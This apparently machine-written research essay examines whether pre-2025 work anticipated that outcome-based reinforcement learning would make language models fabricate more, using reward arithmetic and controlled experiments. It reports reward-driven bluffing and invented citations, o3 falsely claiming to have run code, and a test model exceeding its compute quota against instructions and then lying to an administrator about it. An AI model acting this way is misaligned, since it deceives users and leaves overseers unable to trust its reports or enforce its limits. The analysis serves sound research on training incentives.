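# Whether pre-2025 research anticipated that outcome-based training would worsen fabrication

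## What would count as having anticipated the problem

Outcome-based training means training an AI model by scoring its final result and ignoring the steps that led to it. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The question is whether researchers foresaw, before 2025, that it would make these models fabricate more. Fabrication means presenting something invented as real, whether a fact, a source, a reasoning step or an action the model says it took. Most of the literature calls it hallucination.

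In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of thought before it answers). The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) showed that o3 invented facts about people roughly twice as often as its predecessor, o1. Outside testers also found that o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop it did not have. Outcome-based training was one suspected cause of these fabrications.

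Plenty of pre-2025 writing now sounds like a prediction that outcome-based training would worsen fabrication, but judging whether it was one requires some knowledge of how developers train language models.

### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a fragment of text about plant breeders' rights.

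Fabrication begins in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a base model faithful to the statistics of its training text must make errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which, unlike spelling, follow no pattern the model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. To have anticipated the problem, a researcher must therefore have predicted that a later stage of training would make fabrication worse, not just that language models make things up.

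Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, comes after pretraining. The model learns to reproduce examples of good answers word by word. Lambert says OpenAI used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT followed.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers and something else scores them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two main varieties by the source of the score. An approval-based reward comes from a human who judges the output good, or from a second model that imitates such a human. The standard method for this variety is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, people compared answers to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences. It then trained the main model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score the answers.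 A correctness-based reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a reference answer or running tests on code.

DeepMind tried correctness-based training of language models on grade-school arithmetic problems in 2022, before the method had its current name. Lambert says the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from work he and colleagues published in autumn 2024. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, says the method became the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025. Anyone who warned about it before then had to extrapolate from small experiments or, from September 2024, from OpenAI's o1, so a correct warning deserves more credit and its absence is easier to excuse.

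### Two meanings of "outcome-based"

The standard definition comes from the DeepMind study just mentioned, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). Outcome-based approaches supervise the final result, while process-based approaches supervise each step of the reasoning. The paper includes two meanings of "outcome". In the experiments, the outcome was a number checked against the reference answer. The discussion contrasts process-based feedback with an assistant optimised for the total satisfaction of its users, where the outcome is their approval.

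In the broad sense, outcome-based training is any training that scores the finished product. RLHF qualifies because, as Lambert explains, the reward normally goes to the whole response and not to its individual steps. The rater sees only the finished output, so if it contains the sentence "I ran the script and it returned 4.7", the rater cannot see whether any script ran.

In the narrow sense, outcome-based training uses only automatic checks of correctness. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a typical formulation, in which the reward is 1 at the end of a solution if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with 0 for everything before the end. The supervision is "solely based on the correctness, not on the preference of humans". This definition excludes RLHF. The paper associates human preference with process supervision,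 because step-by-step scores usually come from human judgements of individual steps.

The boundary between outcome-based training and other kinds is blurred in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared training signals for mathematics, used two versions of outcome supervision. One checked only the final answer. The other used a large model trained to judge reasoning, so it could mark down a solution that reached the right answer by a wrong route. The paper found it unclear which version better represented outcome supervision. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model used as a grader may occasionally accept an incorrect bluff, even when it has a reference answer. Developers also combine different kinds of reward. In Lambert's account of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that popularised verifiable rewards, the last stage of training combined automatic checks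 on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

Whether earlier research anticipated the problem depends on which sense of "outcome-based training" is meant. Suppose a researcher warned in 2020 that human raters would reward convincing falsehoods. That is a warning about outcome-based training in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it concerns a different reward. It could even support the use of automatic checks, because persuasive wording does not change the result of a unit test. The o3 episode does not settle which sense is relevant, since OpenAI describes the model's training as "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought" without specifying what earned the reward.

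### The arithmetic of guessing

Each kind of reward can encourage fabrication, though by a different route, and some small sums bring out the difference.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a question. An automatic check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention ("I don't know"). Guessing scores 0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing never has a lower average score than abstaining, however poor the odds. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a lay summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where a blind guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and so still scores better on average than leaving the answer blank. Training makes guessing more likely even if the model never calculates these odds, because about twenty of every hundred guesses at the 20% question score a point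 and no abstention does.

Now subtract a point for each wrong answer. The same guess pays 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining is the better choice. More generally, if *p* is the chance of being right and *c* the penalty for being wrong, a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, so that guessing is worthwhile only above confidence *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. For the stranger's birthday, a penalty of 1/364 of a point would be enough to remove the incentive to guess.

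Their argument is mainly about the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", which can greatly affect rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would average −0.51 against gpt-5-thinking-mini's −0.04.

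The same calculation and remedy apply when the score is a training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that added a separate reward for abstaining to correctness-based training. Moderate abstention rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The incentive to guess therefore comes from giving abstention zero reward, which is usual but not necessary when answers are checked automatically.

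A guess is worth more when the reward depends on a rater's approval than when it depends on an automatic check. If a rater accepts every correct answer and 60% of confident wrong ones, and gives nothing for an abstention, a guess with a 20% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Subtracting 1 for each rejected answer would deter the guess under an automatic check, but here the expected reward would still be 0.36. Without that penalty, an abstention would need a reward above 0.68 to beat the guess. Real raters may give some credit for candour, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

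A model can also raise its score by making its wrong answers more persuasive. If it learns to phrase them so well that the rater accepts 80% of them, the same guess scores 0.84, even though the model is no more accurate than before. A sound automatic check doesn't reward persuasiveness, but when only the final answer counts, the model can invent a reasoning step or falsely claim to have verified the result without lowering its score, as long as the answer passes.

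These calculations describe an incentive to guess on the questions used in training, which are mostly mathematics and code when the reward is based on correctness. They do not show that the habit of guessing will spread to questions about people's lives, let alone to stories about a laptop. To forecast what o3 did, researchers needed some reason to expect the habit to spread.

### Five tests of anticipation

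The sources that may have anticipated the problem include essays, forecasts, experiments and company documents. They differ too much for a single yes-or-no verdict to be meaningful, so five questions apply to each.

1. Was it written before 2025? An explanation published after o3 does not count, however good it is, and an older text counts only for what it contained when it appeared. This rules out Kalai and colleagues, whose paper dates from September 2025.

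2. Did it name a mechanism? The author had to explain how the reward would produce the fabrication, as the sums above do. "Models will game their metrics" is true of a great many systems and explains no particular one.

3. Which reward did it concern? Approval, correctness, or outcomes in general with no distinction drawn.

4. Which fabrication did it concern? Invented facts and sources, invented reasoning steps, and false reports of the model's own actions need not rise and fall together. The incentive to guess accounts well for a made-up birthday. It is less help with an account of code that never ran, where "I can't run code" would have been both true and easy to say.

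5. Did it predict that more training would make things worse? Many authors expected fabrication to survive training, which is a weaker claim, compatible with a rate that falls every year. An author who expected a rise was predicting a direction, and o3 could have proved that author wrong.

Few pre-2025 texts are likely to meet all five criteria, but meeting some of them can still matter. Someone who explained in detail how training on human approval leads models to invent facts, but never considered training on automatic checks, still identified a real problem with RLHF. Whether that person anticipated o3's fabrication depends on how much of it came from training on human approval.

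### How hindsight sharpens a vague warning

Uesato and colleagues cite earlier AI safety writing to the effect that optimising for outcomes may produce models that "execute difficult-to-understand strategies". A reader who knows about o3 can easily connect that phrase to its imaginary laptop, but a reader in 2022 could as easily have thought of a chip layout that no engineer can explain, or a program that wins a game through a bug. A fair way to test an old warning is to ask what result would have counted against it. If o3 had fabricated less than o1, that would not have counted against this one.

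Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for two quite different failures, inventing a birthday and miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's ordinary chat model V3 got the count wrong in all ten trials, whereas its reasoning model R1 spells the word out and counts reliably. Reasoning models may therefore do better on one kind of hallucination and worse on another, so an old sentence about hallucination in general will seem to fit whichever result the reader has in mind.

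A fair count has to include the researchers who expected reinforcement learning to *reduce* fabrication, because after a surprise readers go back to the texts that seem to predict it and neglect the others. Credit for foresight also requires a text that applied the guessing argument to the training of language models before the result came in. Knowing the general principle is not enough, since it is simple and was familiar outside the field. Kalai and colleagues describe as trivial their proof that abstaining never raises the expected score under all-or-nothing marking, and examiners have long known the principle, which is why some school tests deduct marks for wrong answers.

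Outcome-based training may also not have caused the problem. It was a suspected cause in the o3 case, but a model can change in many ways between versions. If the training did not raise the rate of fabrication, then an author who predicted in 2022 that it would was precise but incorrect.

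## Did outcome-based training make fabrication worse?

### The figures for o3

On PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, against 16% for o1. o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. According to OpenAI, this is because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones.

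The numbers fit that explanation. If both rates are shares of all the questions, then 37% of o1's responses were neither correct nor hallucinated, presumably because o1 abstained, compared with 8% of o3's. For every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. o1 was right on about three in four of the questions it attempted, so the extra attempts were much less reliable, as we would expect if o3 was guessing on the harder questions. If a correct answer earned a point and a false one lost a point, o1 would average 0.31 per question and o3 0.26.

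Guessing explains o4-mini's results less well, because it got only 36% of questions right, fewer than o1, and three times as many wrong. OpenAI expected a smaller model to do worse, since it has less knowledge of the world. The gap between the two larger models was narrower on SimpleQA, where o3 hallucinated on 51% of questions and o1 on 44%, with nearly equal accuracy. OpenAI called the effect there minor and wrote that its cause needed more research.

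Comparing o3 with o1 does not isolate the effect of outcome-based training. OpenAI trained both models with the same kind of reinforcement learning, so o1 is not a control without it. The two may also differ in their pretraining text, the amount of reinforcement learning and what it rewarded. The comparison shows that the later reasoning model fabricated more than the earlier one, but it cannot show why.

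### False reports of actions

PersonQA covers invented facts. The evidence on invented actions comes mainly from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that tested a pre-release version of o3 and published its findings in April 2025. Its investigator agents, which are language models, conversed with o3 and tried to steer it towards claiming to have run code. In 71 of the transcripts, o3 claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. Transluce ran the same kind of test on other OpenAI models and found such false claims more often in the o-series reasoning models than in the GPT models.

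The number 71 is not a rate for ordinary use, because the agents were looking for the behaviour. Transluce warned against drawing general conclusions from the comparison between model families. It suggested outcome-based training as one possible cause, but the o-series and GPT models differ in many ways besides their rewards.

OpenAI's system card contains another false report, from a test by Apollo Research, which checks models for deception. The testers gave the model 100 compute credits, too few for an urgent training job, and told it not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the model replied that it had stayed within the original limit, and it made up another reason for its success. However, o3 and o4-mini both scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests, so this example is not evidence of a rising trend.

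### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models from several developers with their reasoning counterparts on three hallucination tests. The reasoning models did worse on all three. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a judge model rated 53% of the answers from DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 as truthful, compared with 45% of those from its reasoning model R1. On HaluEval, where the model must say which of two candidate answers is factually correct, V3 scored 71% and R1 52%.

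Only two of the six pairs bear directly on reinforcement learning. In the other four, the reasoning model is "distilled", which means DeepSeek trained an ordinary model to imitate R1's written reasoning. Some of the largest gaps are in these four pairs. On HaluEval, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38% and the distilled model of the same size scored 12%. Guessing at random between two answers would score about 50%, so the 12% probably reflects some failure besides fabrication, such as replies in a form the grader could not use.

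Li and Ng also offer a three-part theory of why outcome-based training would cause hallucination. They assume the usual all-or-nothing reward for the final answer and write *p* for the model's chance of being correct.

- Unstable updates. The model learns nothing from an attempt that earns zero, so when *p* is small, most attempts produce no update and a rare success produces a large one. The variance of the update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Divided by the square of the average update, it comes to (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 99 when *p* is 0.01. Learning is therefore noisy on hard questions.

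- Forced randomness. To find the rare correct answer, the model has to keep trying varied outputs. Li and Ng argue that training must therefore keep the model's predictions fairly random, which raises the risk of unsupported statements.

- Dead ends. Suppose the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question. Every attempt earns zero, so no attempt is better than another and training supplies no push away from the error. The model stays confidently wrong.

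This theory is an incomplete explanation of o3. Unstable updates could produce errors of any kind, and a dead end explains why false answers survive training but not why they would become more common. The argument about randomness relies on an assumption that often fails in practice. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which basic reinforcement learning made models' outputs much *less* random. Most importantly, the theory treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" as the same because neither earns a reward, so it doesn't address how a model chooses between them.

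Li and Ng also tested a different reward. They split the model's reasoning into sentences and used an automatic checker to compare each with passages from Wikipedia. A supported sentence scored 1, a contradicted one −1 and a neutral one 0. They added the average score to the reward for the final answer and adjusted the updates to discourage false sentences even in correct solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 48% to 83% on HaluEval and from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, and its mathematics improved. It also did better on HaluEval than the same model trained on the answer reward alone. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce hallucination when the reward also depends on whether the reasoning is factually accurate, but this comparison does not show whether the answer-only reward did any harm.

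### The same model under different rewards

To find out whether a reward causes fabrication, researchers need to start from one model, train copies of it under different rewards and compare the results with the original. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on four sets of factual questions. They ran every test twice, once with retrieved documents and once without.

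One copy received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. Another received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm was GRPO, which most experiments in this area use. It samples several answers to the same question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

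Suppose a group contains one abstention and one invented answer. Under the two-valued reward, both score −1, which equals the group average, so GRPO favors neither. If the group also contains a correct answer, GRPO discourages the abstention and the invention equally. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention in the original pair scores 0 and the invention scores −1, which is the one-point penalty from the earlier arithmetic. The average is −0.5, so GRPO encourages the abstention and discourages the invention.

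The table gives the averages over the four question sets that Wei and colleagues report. The abstention figures are 100% minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers: before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward | Abstentions: before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 61.4% | 70.6% | 12.9% | 15.9% | 0.8% | 68.5% |
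| Llama, from memory | 53.1% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 46.5% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% | 2.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama, with documents | 54.1% | 47.7% | 18.8% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 36.8% |

The two-valued reward nearly eliminated abstention in all four cases, but the share of wrong answers rose in only three, the exception being Llama with documents. Every question ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so the change in wrong answers equals the drop in abstentions minus the gain in correct answers. For Llama with documents, abstention fell by 8.1 points and accuracy rose by 14.5, so wrong answers fell by 6.4 points. For Qwen from memory, abstention fell by 15.1 points and accuracy rose by only 5.9, so wrong answers rose by 9.2 points.

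Rewarding only correct answers therefore makes the model better at finding answers but also trains it out of admitting ignorance. Fabrication gets worse when admissions of ignorance fall by more than correct answers rise, which is more likely when the model has to answer from memory and training cannot supply the missing facts. o3's results on PersonQA follow the same pattern as those of the models that got worse, with 29 points fewer unanswered questions and 12 points more correct ones.

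In the same experiments, supervised fine-tuning also produced this result. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the models on the correct answers, and these copies gave more wrong answers than those trained with the two-valued reward in all four cases, up to 79% for Qwen answering from memory. Imitating an answer to every question also teaches a model to always answer. A baseline trained with RLHF stayed much closer to the original model, within five percentage points.

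Accuracy was 5.7 to 10.3 points lower under the three-valued reward than under the two-valued one, because some of the guesses that the model no longer made would have been correct. A developer who judges models by accuracy alone would choose the one trained with the two-valued reward, which fabricates more. Kalai and colleagues warned of this, though without a training experiment to support it.

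The loss of abstention occurs in mathematics as well as trivia. Hu and colleagues report 2025 research by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer mathematics problems that have no answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues restored the refusals by adding unanswerable problems to the training set and rewarding refusal only on those problems.

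### Correct answers with invented support

A reward for correct answers could also affect the reasoning a model writes before its answer, even though the reward doesn't depend on that reasoning. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training will favour whichever is easier or more reliable to produce, a valid derivation or a fabricated one. This would increase fabrication only if fabricating a derivation were easier or more reliable than producing a valid one.

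In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested this with a model that searches medical literature before answering exam questions. The model must summarize the evidence, citing a retrieved passage for each claim, and then give its answer. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate examples filtered for correct answers and well-supported claims. They then applied reinforcement learning to that model, in one version rewarding only correct answers.

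After the answer-only training, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, and the share of fabricated claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The summaries also covered less of the evidence that physicians considered important. As training went on, accuracy kept rising and the claims gradually became less well supported.

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to a shortcut in which the model answers from what it learned in earlier training and adds citations afterwards, instead of working from the documents. They illustrate the danger with a model that recommends the right heart drug but cites a 38% reduction in cardiovascular events when the trial found 14%. To test this explanation, they replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. The answer-only model's accuracy fell by just 5 points, so it had made little use of the passages it cited. The model they trained to stay faithful to its sources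 lost 17 points.

That model earned credit for a correct answer only if an automatic checker found that every claim in its summary cited a passage that supported it. Well-supported claims earned a further bonus. Fabrication fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than the answer-only version's. With the bonus but not the citation requirement, fabrication was 12.8%. With neither, it was 28.5%, even though the reward still included terms for relevant searches and brevity. The missing check on claims is therefore the main cause of the increase.

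"Fabricated" here covers any claim without a citation, even a true one, and any claim that the cited passage does not support. Some of the rise from 16.5% to 31.8% may therefore be careless citing rather than invention. The gate also rewarded nearly the same property that the test measured, which favours the faithful model. However, Chen and colleagues used a different model as the judge, and physicians' ratings moved in the same direction. A repeat with a 14-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern. This experiment is the clearest evidence that a reward can increase invented justification while answers improve, and unlike the trivia experiments, it does not depend on a choice between guessing and abstaining.

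### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

Both of those experiments compare a few rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov try to predict, before training starts, whether a model will learn to bluff under a given reward. Their main example is a model that must judge whether a short program is correct.

If the program has a bug, the model can say so and give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. An automatic check can confirm this by running the program. The model can also say that the program is correct, and no finite set of tests can fully confirm that. Suppose the reward pays an amount *b* whenever the model says "correct", without checking, and an amount *r* whenever the counterexample works. On a program with a bug, saying "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples, and otherwise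 nothing. The attempt is worth *pr* on average, so it pays better than the bluff only when

*pr* / *b* > 1.

If *p* = 0.7, *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, an attempt earns 0.7 on average and a bluff earns 0.8, a ratio of 0.875. If GRPO samples eight answers to one faulty program, two bluffs and six attempts, the expected average reward is (2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.7)/8 = 0.725. The bluffs are 0.075 above that average and the attempts 0.025 below it, so the update makes bluffing more likely. The update would favor attempts instead if the developer raised *r* above 1.14 or cut *b* below 0.7, or if the model found counterexamples more than 80% of the time.

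A reward can have this effect even if its designers didn't intend to reward bluffs. If a grader accepts four out of five unsupported claims and gives one point for each one it accepts, a bluff also earns 0.8 points on average.

This calculation uses the success rate at the start of training, but that rate changes. The automatic check rewards only counterexamples that work, so the model gets better at finding them. The race in the title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffing. If *p* in the example passed 0.8 while the model was still making attempts, honesty would begin to earn more reward than bluffing, and the model would recover. If bluffs crowded out the attempts first, the model would have none left to improve.

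Bottman and Oblomkov studied the race mostly on logic puzzles, where the model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded an unproved "yes" to imitate the program that no test can prove correct. On the easier puzzles, all four runs at a ratio of 0.95 lost most of their honesty and then recovered, ending with honest answers to 68–85% of the puzzles where the answer was no. At 0.93, one of two runs collapsed, and at 0.80 all of them did. If the worked example behaved like these puzzles, its ratio of 0.875 would be too low for honesty to win.

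For comparison, they ran a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving did not increase it. In the nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the runs with a real check survived and two ended in between. Checking the attempts therefore has an effect beyond the average reward it gives.

The threshold also shifts because of the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training the model to say it there makes it more likely to say it about faulty programs too. Early in training this extra pull can outweigh a payment that favours honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov write the full condition as

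*pr* / *b* > 1 + *κ*,

with *p* now weighted towards the items on which the model still gives both verdicts, and *κ* (kappa) standing for the pull from the items where the unchecked verdict is right. *κ* shrinks as the model settles on the right answer for those items. A run with a ratio a little above 1 can therefore become less honest at first and then recover. On the logic puzzles the early dip was small, from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%. On code, runs at a ratio of 1.25 fell almost to zero and were still climbing when training ended.

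A larger reward for honesty is not always better, because the same coupling works in reverse. At a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to find fault too often. After 100 training steps, they judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. A ratio of 2 did not cause a lasting drop like this.

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in any of the seven combinations of model and task. One of the seven used the familiar reward that penalises mistakes but not abstention, on grade-school mathematics. Abstention is the safe option there, so too harsh a penalty causes the opposite failure, in which the model says it doesn't know the answer to problems it can solve.

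Bottman and Oblomkov call the behaviour bluffing because the collapsed models still had the relevant information. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to separate puzzles where the answer was yes from those where it was no. After collapse, the classifier's scores still correctly ranked 92% to 99% of pairs containing one puzzle of each kind, although the model now answered yes to nearly every puzzle.

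The experiments are small, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, at most 200 training steps and often a single run per setting. The threshold has not been tested for much larger models on open-ended tasks. The work does add a precise reason why the same training method can produce honest or dishonest models. When only answers with a valid proof or refutation were rewarded, so that *b* was zero, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

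### Evidence against a general effect

Outcome-based training does not always increase fabrication, since reasoning models do not reliably fabricate more than ordinary ones. In Li and Ng's own results, o1 was more truthful than OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests, for example 70% against 63% on HaluEval. The reasoning model o1-preview had also done better in OpenAI's 2024 tests.

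The increase in fabrication from o1 to o3 did not continue in later models either. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning. Among its small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini, mainly by abstaining. These comparisons are as uncontrolled as the one between o1 and o3, so they cannot show which change brought the improvement. But they do show that reasoning models do not necessarily fabricate more with each generation.

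Researchers disagree on how to interpret the evidence. Hu and colleagues see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but say it is debated whether this holds for models that have been through a complete training process. They cite a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning followed by correctness-based training reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng, in contrast, found increases even when supervised fine-tuning came first. Chen and colleagues' medical model also had careful supervised training first, yet the answer-only reward doubled its fabrication rate, so such training is not sufficient protection.

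Much of this disagreement probably comes from the question itself. "Complete training" describes the order of the stages but not what each stage rewarded. Two developers can follow the same sequence and get opposite results if only one gives credit for abstention.

### The rewards that increase fabrication

The controlled experiments suggest that outcome-based training worsens fabrication under certain conditions. Rewarding correct answers makes a model invent more facts when abstaining scores no higher than a wrong answer and accuracy improves too little to offset the drop in abstentions. It makes a model invent more justifications when only the final answer is scored and unsupported explanations are easier to produce than supported ones. More generally, a reward encourages bluffing when an unchecked claim has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

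Changing those conditions reduced fabrication within the same kind of training. Wei and colleagues still scored only the finished answer, so their training remained outcome-based in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues also checked the supporting claims, which moves some way towards process-based training. Outcome-based training as such is therefore too broad an explanation for fabrication.

The case is weakest for false reports of actions, which none of these experiments counted. Under the bluffing model, a reward could produce such reports if a grader credited the statement "I ran the code" without looking for a record of the run, since the statement would then work like an unchecked verdict. That would fit o3's claim to have run code on a laptop, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3's training included such a reward.

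An accurate forecast before 2025 would therefore have had to identify what the reward didn't check or gave no credit for, rather than only predict that rewarding results leads to fabrication.

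## Early warnings that human raters would reward convincing falsehoods

Before 2025, reinforcement learning for language models mostly used human approval as the reward. Researchers who asked what a reward fails to measure therefore looked first at human raters, and worried that they would reward whatever looked right. This concern predates ChatGPT and first arose in work with a robot.

### The robot hand that pretended to grasp

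In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on human judgements instead of a hand-written score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the system was trained on its predictions, as in the later RLHF for language models. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

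*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the method, includes an example of raters being fooled. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, "so that it only appeared to be grasping it". This worked because the raters could not judge depth from the picture. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

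This case already contains the whole mechanism. The raters approved of what looked like success, the robot found a way to look successful without doing the task, and training reinforced that behavior. The remedy gave the raters a better view but did not change the training method. The pose even resembles a false report of an action, since it gave the impression that the hand had done something it had not. But OpenAI concluded only that in some domains the method can lead to "policies that trick the evaluators", and did not mention language.

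An appendix to the paper contains a less dramatic example of the same problem. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torques, and a reward that represents that person's preferences leaves out anything they cannot see.

They also found that the network's predictions went out of date when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In some runs, an agent playing the video game Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The raters had not been fooled into approving this behavior, and fresh comparisons during training prevented it. Fresh comparisons would not have exposed the problem with the robot hand, because there the raters themselves were mistaken.

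### Persuasion as an easy target

In *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how humanity might gradually lose control of its future, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, gave the idea a much broader form. He argued that trial and error works well for goals we can measure quickly and badly for the rest, and that machine learning widens this gap by making trial and error far more powerful. The first contrast on his list is "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true", and the next is between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. A confident fabrication achieves the easier goal in both pairs because it persuades people and makes them feel less uncertain.

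The essay is about companies, investors, police forces and legislatures, and it doesn't discuss language models or raters, so it isn't a forecast of fabricating chatbots. Christiano did expect the measured goals and the real ones to drift apart over time, but he also expected people to keep up "for a while" by noticing problems and improving their measures. The essay is therefore as consistent with a new model fabricating less than the last one as with it fabricating more.

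The essay's advantage over the more specific warnings that followed is that its argument covers any goal that is easy to measure. Whether an answer matches a reference answer is very easy to measure, so the argument applies to that kind of reward as well as to human ratings, though Christiano did not discuss the difference.

### Language models enter the argument

*Alignment of Language Agents*, published in March 2021 by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, applied these concerns to systems that act only by producing text. It warned that any system with an incentive to be convincing may end up deceiving people, because it is "sometimes easier to convince a human of a simple lie, than a complicated truth".

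The warning is weaker in context, because they were discussing debate, a proposal they supported in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They hoped that the arguments people find convincing would mostly be the true and useful ones. In a separate passage on gaming, they noted that a system can exploit a reward model trained on human feedback when "the human is fooled by the agent's behaviour", but they gave no example of this from language. Their text summarisation example was closer to the endless Pong rallies, because the trained system scored highly on the reward model but poorly with people.

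Kenton and colleagues also offered a definition of deception, which they adapted from research on animal signals. A system's message is deceptive when three things hold:

- a person registers the message, or its absence;
- the person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if some claim were true;
- the claim is false.

The benefit can simply be a higher reward, and the system need not intend to deceive. A false message that brings no benefit is an error rather than deception.

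This definition sorts the fabrications of later models quite well. If a rater gives a higher mark because a model wrote "I ran the script," and no script ran, the sentence meets all three conditions. An invented birthday that an automatic check marks as wrong gets no reward, so it counts as an error, even though guessing is rewarded on average. Kenton and colleagues thought the distinction useful because developers cannot prevent every error, but they do decide what benefits the system.

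Later that year, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for truthfulness standards, gave a fuller account of how training could produce falsehoods. It described a loop in which a language model writes a text, receives a signal and becomes more likely to write texts that score well. The signal might be a paid worker's rating, or a response such as clicking on a headline or donating to a campaign. If people do not reliably penalise falsehoods, the system "will probably produce some falsehoods". People often fail to penalise them because checking a claim takes time, while anyone can tell at once whether it is witty or appealing.

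They thought this could happen without bad intentions. The system's owner may want only clicks, and the system may barely represent the difference between true and false. It needs to produce a range of plausible statements and learn which ones do well. They thought the owner would probably notice the falsehoods eventually but might have little reason to fix a system that was performing well.

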